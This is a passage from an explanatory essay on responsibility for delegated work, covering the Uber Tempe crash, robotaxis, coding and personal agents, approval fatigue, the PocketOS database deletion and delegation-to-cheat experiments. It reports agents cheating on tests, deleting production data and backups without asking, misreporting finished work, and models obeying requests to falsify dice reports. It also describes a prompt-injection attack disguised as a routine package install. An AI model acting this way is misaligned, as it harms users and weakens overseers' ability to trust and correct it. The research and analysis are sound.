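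The argument does not work for the Tempe crash. People can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing its details. Nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. But Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, and its engineers had chosen the rules that discarded her earlier positions and delayed the braking. Responsibility was hard to assign because so many people had contributed, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

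The argument is stronger when even the kind of harm was hard to foresee. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home with robots that help residents stand up. The makers have consulted physical therapists, and the robots adapt to each resident. A resident's unusual way of expressing a preference combines with the noise of a lawnmower outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders.

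Porter argues that people can be responsible for a harm without having control and knowledge at the moment it happens. Their responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the choice to drink. In this case, the earlier decision was to delegate, and it has principals at two levels. High-level principals design, constrain and approve the machine, and low-level principals put it to work. The harm is attributable to all of them, so others may judge their conduct. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk to others.

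Porter uses attributability only to identify whose decision others may examine. This weakens a possible objection, that Porter has simply dropped the conditions that made the argument difficult. A principal who decides to use a machine knows that it may go wrong but may have no idea how, so the objection would be serious if attributability already implied guilt.

In the Tempe crash, Porter's test applies to far more than Vasquez's conduct. Developing safer cars may justify some risk to the public, but hardly the risk of driving at 45 mph with one unchecked operator and Volvo's emergency braking switched off, since Uber later continued its tests at no more than 25 mph, with two operators and the braking switched on. Vasquez's role is harder to classify. She switched on the software, as a low-level principal would, but only because Uber employed her to do so.

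Baum and colleagues offer another reply, strict moral answerability. A principal whose role includes guarding against a kind of harm must answer for that harm even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. This resembles the rule that makes a blameless employer pay for an employee's wrongs, except that the principal owes an explanation instead of money. She escapes blame if she can justify what she did or show that she could not have known better. The manager of Porter's care home would have to explain to the resident why the home used the robot and what it had done to make the robot safe.

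On this view, several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues developed the view for a single human principal and left companies for later work. In the Tempe case, many people owed Herzberg's family an explanation, but no criminal court ever required one from Uber's managers.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard that can be applied before anything goes wrong. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, which Baum and colleagues explain:

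- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A person in the road is a reason to slow down, but for about four seconds after detecting Herzberg, Uber's software drove as if the road were empty. When it then predicted a collision, it still held off braking because its designers had prioritized avoiding false alarms. The software alone therefore failed the tracking condition. The car and an attentive operator could have met it together, but that depended on whether Vasquez was paying attention, which Uber rarely checked.

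The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez had learned about the system's limitations in training, the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash, and she was able to take control. On a lenient reading, this was enough. But the engineers who designed the braking delay were not in the car, and Vasquez could not tell when the delay had begun. The head of operations, who was also the safety manager, had no experience managing safety. If one trained person is enough, a company can satisfy the condition by putting that person behind the wheel, which is also how it creates a moral crumple zone. A stricter version would require that person to have a realistic chance of noticing a failure in time.

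### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Some taxis now drive with no operator at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, including about 92 million in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Waymo reports that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

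The second figure amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies the cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, luck could have kept the count low, but even if the cars' true average over that distance were nine, it would still be about 85 percent below the human figure. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on mapped city roads and that the most catastrophic crashes are too rare to say much about. It also reports that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data, so somebody outside the company can examine this record, unlike the one Leeson wrote for Barings.

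Uber's software still needed a supervisor in 2018, so these results do not show that the car could safely have driven without one. But the software failed rarely enough for the supervisor to stop watching. A car that can safely drive alone does not depend on a supervisor's attention, though the company still has to test it before removing the supervisor and study its mistakes afterwards.

Removing the driver also changes who is accountable for ordinary traffic offences. If a driverless car makes an illegal turn, a police officer has nobody to ticket. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, the officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company then has to deal with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants its operating permit and can suspend it. Suspension is a much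 greater threat than a traffic fine to a company with thousands of cars.

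## Software agents that act on a user's accounts and files

By late 2026, people were also delegating work to software agents that could do almost anything their users could do at a keyboard. This is a wider range of tasks than a robotaxi's, which does one kind of job on streets its makers have mapped. Coding agents read a program's files, change them, run the result and fix what fails. Personal agents work through the accounts their users connect, so they can send email, move appointments and buy things.

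Both kinds combine a language model, which produces the next step, with an ordinary program that carries out the step and passes the result back to the model. Developers call each step a tool call, whether it opens a file or sends a message. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final report or a question, or the user interrupts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

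### One task from instruction to result

Suppose the owner of a coffee roastery tells an agent, "Beans have gone up. Put the new prices on our website and let the wholesale customers know." This is open delegation, because she specifies two results and leaves the agent to work out which pages show prices, which customers buy wholesale and how to tell them about the increase.

| Step | Approve beforehand | Watch and interrupt | Undo |
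|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the price list, website files and address book | She chooses which folders and accounts to connect | Possible, but reading takes seconds | Nothing to undo unless data leaks |
| Proposes a plan | She accepts, changes or rejects it | Not needed | Easy |
| Edits the price page | She approves each edit or lets them all through | She can stop it partway | She restores the old version, if one exists |
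| Publishes the page | She approves it | Hardly any time | She restores the old page, but someone may have ordered |
| Emails 40 customers | She reads the draft | Hardly any time | She can only send a correction |
| Reports that it has finished | Not applicable | Not applicable | She checks the website and her sent mail |

Choosing which accounts an agent can access is the only control that needs no later attention from the user. An agent without access to her bank account cannot empty it, however badly it misunderstands her instructions. The emails it sends need her attention most, because she can't take them back.

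An agent's final report is a poor substitute for checking its work. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that one agent's accurate summary can be identical to another's that was worded to avoid further questions. One remedy Lumbroso describes is to require agents to state in every completion report what they did not verify. The roaster would learn more from a note that the agent never looked at the mobile version of the page than from "Done".

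### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval by default for every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also turn on full automatic approval. In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

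More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users seem to have trusted the agent less by this measure, though more by the previous one.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let actions run without approving each one and interrupt when something looks wrong.

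Some rough arithmetic shows how much this can explain. Let a be the share of turns that users interrupt when they approve each step, and b the share when they approve everything automatically. If a and b stayed the same and only the mix of sessions changed, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.05, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.09$$

which gives $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.21$. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often once they stopped approving steps. That is a very large jump, so other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after 20.

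Neither figure measures how much supervision remained. Interruptions reflect only supervision that led the user to act, so a user who watches closely for an hour and sees nothing wrong looks the same in the data as one who isn't watching.

In 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, though the study could not show whether it asked at the right moments.

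The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among customers' own agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

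### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The safety operator in Uber's self-driving test car had a similar problem, since almost everything she watched for hours was fine.

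Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second program, called a classifier, checks each tool call. The classifier is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent. Of these, testers had approved 800. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so 137 commands failed both checks and 110 passed both. With a tester and the classifier working together, the share caught would have been

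$$\frac{137 + 800 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

A human reviewer would therefore have added about half a percentage point to what the classifier caught alone.

The testers risked nothing of their own, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for independent confirmation.

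Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison still doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as routine work, such as a software package whose instructions ask the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing. Willison thinks it is safer to keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

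Users took more care over plans than over single commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms the user can judge, and the user reviews it once instead of answering a request every few seconds. This fits Baum and colleagues' argument for moving supervision to before the work starts.

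On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. The autonomy study therefore describes a setup that many users no longer have. Switching on automatic approval used to be some evidence of trust, but a user who sees no prompts now may only have kept the default. She also depends on the classifier, which is made by the same company as the agent it checks.

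### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how delegation to software fails. It defines a delegation failure as a case in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out a task. An agent that reports a fix it never made has failed in this sense, while an agent that tries to fix a program and cannot has only reached a limit of its abilities.

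Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 that described failures, drew up categories from these, and used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed. This gave 23 categories in seven groups. They then used the model again and found 4,367 posts that reported failures, describing 6,623 separate instances.

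| Group | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on long after progress has stopped |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expresses more certainty than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals a restaurant's customers by name |
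| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marks failing tests to be skipped |

When checked against human annotators' labels, the model was usually right when it labelled a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures they found. The shares also depend on what people choose to post about, mostly in coding forums. Mittal and colleagues therefore used the posts only to identify the kinds of failure that occur.

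A survey of 73 people who used agents heavily examined how common the failures were. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories. For each category, some participants recognised the failure from their own experience. Fifteen of the 17 who read about an agent agreeing with its user against the evidence had seen this happen, but only one of the 14 who read about an agent exposing private information had. How often Reddit users reported a failure had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

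Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated bypassing security controls as the most severe category, at 4.24 out of 5, and five of the 17 who read about it had experienced it. But people can report only the failures they notice, so this one would look rare in the survey even if agents often bypassed security controls unseen.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. However, the study recruited frequent users, so it left out anyone who had stopped using agents because of a bad failure.

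Instructions were the most common remedy participants described afterwards, at 36 percent, but those whose agent had misrepresented its work tended to start checking the work themselves. One participant now inspects the list of file changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. A separate program keeps that list, so it is a better record than the profits Leeson reported himself.

Users also complained, in 81 instances, that an agent kept asking permission when it should have proceeded. In 276 instances, an agent took a consequential step without asking. A general instruction to ask more often would reduce the second problem but worsen the first.

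### Agents that cheat

An agent cheats when it passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. Researchers call this reward hacking, because models can learn it from training that rewards them for passing checks. It harms the person who delegated the task, unlike cheating that people want an agent to do for them.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and also counted agents that crossed boundaries. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The figures for Claude and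 Grok in the table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
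| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each task, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 tasks would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

At 4.1 percent it would be about 98 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because a user's own tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The gap between the models is more useful, because a user who switched from the worst model to the best would avoid nearly all of this cheating without doing any more checking.

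When agents work in teams, rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop others from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still did.

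The effect carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. Staff at the fundraising company's Site D probably needed several clean weeks between them to realize that nobody was checking, but these agents needed only one example in a shared file. A supervisor who catches a cheat should therefore probably remove it from the record as well as reject it.

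### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of the system that customers do not use. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without asking first.

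With a single command, an AI agent erased a PocketOS storage volume that held both the live database and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* explains that the agent had found a token, a kind of digital key, that PocketOS had not realised would permit this. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. The data was eventually recovered.

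PocketOS had delegated a task in the practice copy to the agent and let it decide how to do it. The agent chose a method that went far beyond the task. Something could have stopped it at four points.

- The agent could have asked. In Anthropic's autonomy study, requests for missing credentials or access made up 12 percent of the reasons Claude stopped, so this was a normal thing for it to do.
- A person could have refused the command. If people at work are like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about one in seven would have.
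- The token could have had narrower powers.
- The backups could have been somewhere the token did not reach.

Only the last two work without anyone paying attention. They also work however fast the agent acts, which matters because nobody can watch a command, understand it and interrupt it in nine seconds. In September 2026 another coding agent deleted roughly 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes this to a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, which caused the agent to mistake where the test copy ended.

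Cross also describes how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages on 4 November 2026, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox, which stored his files, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. PocketOS had let its agent's key give access to its backups, much as Barings had let its trader run the back office.

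*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. About 17 percent involved destructive actions, but a classifier rated only 3.4 percent of all the reports as severe.

In both stories the agent also produced a confession. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's message to Baude, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his agent's written admission, and The Verge warns readers to be sceptical of details that come from the chatbot. A model can generate a plausible apology that does not describe what went wrong. A confession is also not accountability in Bovens's sense, because the software faces no consequences.

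Crane blamed "systemic failures" by the AI and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. At least four firms contributed to the deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor's developer built the tool around it, Railway let one command erase the backups, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The rental companies had chosen none of this and had a contract only with PocketOS.

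### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for such software concerns a much simpler program, the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website stated that the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

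Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued, among other things, that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

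The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning extends easily to a program that issues refunds or changes bookings, because it rests on the airline having chosen to offer the chatbot to customers and having been able to test it. Moffatt had no say in offering the chatbot and no way to test it.

If a user's personal agent books a non-refundable flight to the wrong Portland, the user may have to pay for it and then try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The airline did nothing careless, and nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed what it did.

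### California rules out one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a stronger form of Air Canada's argument. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still allows other defences. If a Californian rental firm had sued PocketOS over lost bookings, PocketOS could not have argued that the agent acted by itself, but it could have argued that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that Railway was partly to blame. The firm would still have had to prove its case. The law therefore closes the responsibility gap only in part, because the victim of a harm that nobody could have foreseen may still go uncompensated.

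Because the law covers both developers and users, it does not settle how to divide liability for a loss between them. Users can change permissions and keep separate backups, while developers can change how often the agent asks for confirmation before deleting something. A court that wanted to prevent future losses would consider which of them could have avoided the current one with less effort or expense.

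### Should the law treat software as an agent?

Agency law already covers people who act for others without constant supervision, so some legal scholars have turned to it for guidance on software agents. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law and economics of agency to identify what can go wrong, including agents that have information their principals lack, have too much discretion or serve somebody else's interests. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work unchanged. A principal can offer an employee a bonus or threaten dismissal, but neither has much effect on a program, and monitoring is difficult when the program acts fast and the reasons for its actions are unclear. Kolt therefore wants new ways to make agents' activity visible and assign liability for it.

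In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl are more optimistic. They point out that an AI agent has to act through other companies' software, which can refuse or limit its requests. For example, Railway's system could have required a second confirmation before erasing a volume. They also argue that software should not become a legal person and that people should remain responsible for what it does.

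Cheong and co-authors object to the comparison itself, warning that users who think of software as their agent will assume that it owes them duties of loyalty, which no software owes. People who count on that loyalty check less. For example, the user of a shopping agent may never ask whether its maker earns more when the agent chooses one shop over another.

Both sides can be right because they use agency law differently. Kolt uses it to list the problems a regulator should look for, which does not require software to owe anyone a duty. The warning is about what users infer from the word "agent". Placing the duty of loyalty on the company that supplies the agent could satisfy both sides. A company has money and can lose a lawsuit, so the user would have reason to rely on its promise not to take secret commissions.

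#### Where the word "agent" puts the blame

A related argument is that calling software an agent shifts blame from its makers to the program. Computing ran a headline about a coding agent that "goes rogue", which implies that the agent turned disloyal, and left out the token, the backups and the four firms. An apology from the agent adds to the effect because readers take it as a confession.

The law has resisted this so far, as the Air Canada decision and the Californian statute show. The effect of the word "agent" on public opinion is less clear. Crane called the software an agent throughout and still blamed the companies.

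"Agent" can also mean someone who acts for somebody else. In that sense, the obvious person to hold responsible is the principal, who for a personal agent is the user. Both senses draw attention away from the company that trained the model and decided when it should check with the user. For example, a traveller whose agent bought her a ticket to the wrong Portland chose to delegate, but she had no say in whether the agent would ask which Portland she meant.

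## Experiments in which people delegate a task they could cheat on

People sometimes gain when their agents behave badly, and some may delegate for that reason. Researchers have tested this with games in which people can take money unfairly, or lie to get it, and can either do so themselves or have an agent do it.

### Handing over an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, made up of a principal, a possible agent and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth three Swiss francs each. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the principal and the agent 9 each and left the recipients with 1 each. The principal could choose the split or pass the choice to the agent, who could not refuse it. One recipient, drawn at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from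 the other players.

The table shows how many points recipients took away on average.

| What happened | From the principal | From the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Principal delegated, agent chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Principal delegated, agent chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Principal chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Principals who delegated an unfair choice lost less than a third as much as those who made it themselves. Principals who delegated still lost more than agents who had no say in an unfair split, presumably because the principals could have guaranteed a fair one.

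Delegating also paid best. Of the agents who got to choose, 40 percent chose the unfair split, so a principal who delegated could expect

$$0.4 \times (9 - 1.31) + 0.6 \times (5 - 0.24) \approx 5.93$$

points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split herself and about 4.8 for choosing the fair one. In this version 56 percent of principals delegated. When recipients had no power to punish, only 17 percent did. Other students played the game for ten rounds, and their rate of delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five. The recipients never learned to punish those principals more.

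This is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame, but not that delegating made the outcomes worse. About 39 percent of groups ended up with the unfair split with delegation, compared with 38 percent when recipients could punish but principals could not delegate. There were only 36 and 32 groups, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

To shift blame, the principal also has to give up the decision itself. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let some principals make the decision and have a spokesperson announce it. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the principal and the spokesperson more for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it.

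### How much of the blame moves

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people blame whoever did most to make the unfair outcome likely. Let $p_0$ be the chance of an unfair split before anyone has acted, and $p_1$ the chance once the principal has delegated. If the agent then chooses the unfair split, the chance rises to 1, and the principal's share of the responsibility is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

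or zero if delegating made the unfair split less likely. In the experiment $p_0$ was about 0.39 and $p_1$ was 0.40, so the principal's share was about 2 percent and the agent's about 98. This measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment. One based on how unequal the outcome was explained 21 percent, and one based on how unkind each person's action was explained 29 percent.

The measure describes fairly well how people assign blame, but it is too lenient as a standard for how they should. A principal who could have ensured a fair split escapes nearly all responsibility by finding an agent no worse than the average principal. The measure is much stricter on principals who use predictable agents. If everyone knows that the agent will choose the unfair split, $p_1$ is 1 and the principal bears all the responsibility.

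In another version, principals could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When it did, recipients took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 when she chose the unfair split herself. Delegating to a person reduced her punishment more than delegating to the die did.

Recipients also punished less when the die produced the unfair split. They took a total of 3.66 points from the principal and the agent, compared with about 5 when either of them chose that split. This is roughly a quarter less punishment for the same harm, a small version of the responsibility gap that philosophers fear with autonomous machines.

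### Choosing an agent who will be selfish

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Unlike Bartling and Fischbacher's principals, they could choose their agents, and they tended to choose those who gave the least. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing.

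In this arrangement, nobody has to ask for anything selfish. The principal only hires someone, and the agent can feel that he is only doing the job she hired him for. An agent who wants to be hired again also has a reason to give less away next time. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, a principal who picks an agent because he is stingy is largely responsible for the result. However, an onlooker could see this only by comparing the agent with those she turned down.

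Not everyone uses agents as cover for selfish choices. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people chose whether to delegate a decision about sharing money. Those who kept the decision gave less than agents did, possibly because the most selfish people feel no need for cover. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), principals set targets that respected a third party's interests, but the agents on average took money from that third party.

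### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, running 13 experiments across four main studies, with samples totalling about 4,800 people. Most used a standard honesty test in which participants see ten die rolls and report them, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

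In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| Method | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a false number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Choose a data set in which reports exceeded rolls | About 50% |
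| General goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, regardless of which method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, close to the actual 15 percent. But random choices would also have put only 14 percent of people at the setting for full profit. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, which comes to at least 28 percent of everyone who used it. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers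 reported instead of counting honest people. The dial probably did increase cheating, but the honesty rates of 95 and 15 percent are not quite comparable.

### Which agents obeyed

In the third study, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a language model. The principals said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked the person and the language model for it about equally often.

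The agents' responses differed far more than the requests did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, whom they paid up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. To make the comparison fair, neither kind of agent was told whether the principal had been writing to a person or a machine. Nearly all agents obeyed requests for honesty. When the principal wanted ten sixes, many people reported the true rolls and lost money by doing so, while GPT-4 almost always obeyed.

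The fourth study replaced the dice with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35 percent tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. In the two games, human agents complied with about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating. Four language models complied with about 95 percent of these requests in the dice game and 60 percent in the tax game. In the dice game, the rate was 98 percent for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79 percent for Llama 3.3.

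#### What the safeguards changed

The researchers then added one of three messages for the models. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. The second stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third told the model that it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put the message either in the hidden instructions that a company can give a model or at the end of the principal's request.

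GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. In the dice game, the other three models kept complying with most requests to cheat unless the outright ban came at the end of the principal's message. In the tax game, milder reminders at the end of the message also worked, except with Llama.

This makes cheating hard to prevent. A general warning in the hidden instructions would be easy to apply everywhere, but it had little effect. The ban that worked had to name the specific lie and appear in the message from the person who wanted it told. A company could add that ban to users' messages automatically, but only for kinds of cheating it had anticipated.

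### Newer models

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are out of date. Results in tests published in 2026 vary widely by model and task.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told models to hide evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine cases out of ten and GLM 4.7 in all ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had misreported die rolls for almost anyone who asked, consistently refused. Models, like people, may refuse to cover up a violent crime but still cheat over a few cents.

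A model that refuses a wicked order may still cheat on an ordinary task. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks with a conflicting test and counted it as cheating if they altered the test or wrote a special case to pass it. They cheated in 64 percent of 2,640 attempts. GPT-5.2 cheated in all 60 of its attempts and never disclosed the conflict. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested agents in teams. When an agent's teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, four other models cheated at least 78 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time.

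Nobody had asked these agents to cheat, so the figures cannot simply replace those of Köbis and colleagues. They matter here because a principal who asks only for a result, without hinting at cheating, may still get a dishonest one from some models but not others.

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the dice experiments. In it, 600 principals told either a person or an AI agent how strongly to put profit before accuracy, with a charity bearing any loss. Delegating to the AI agents, which ran on three language models, did more harm than delegating to people. Principals also made more unethical requests of machines than of people. Earlier evidence for this was weaker. The dice game showed no clear difference, and in the tax game principals wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of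 their income and people to declare 85.0 percent.

### Does vagueness explain the cheating?

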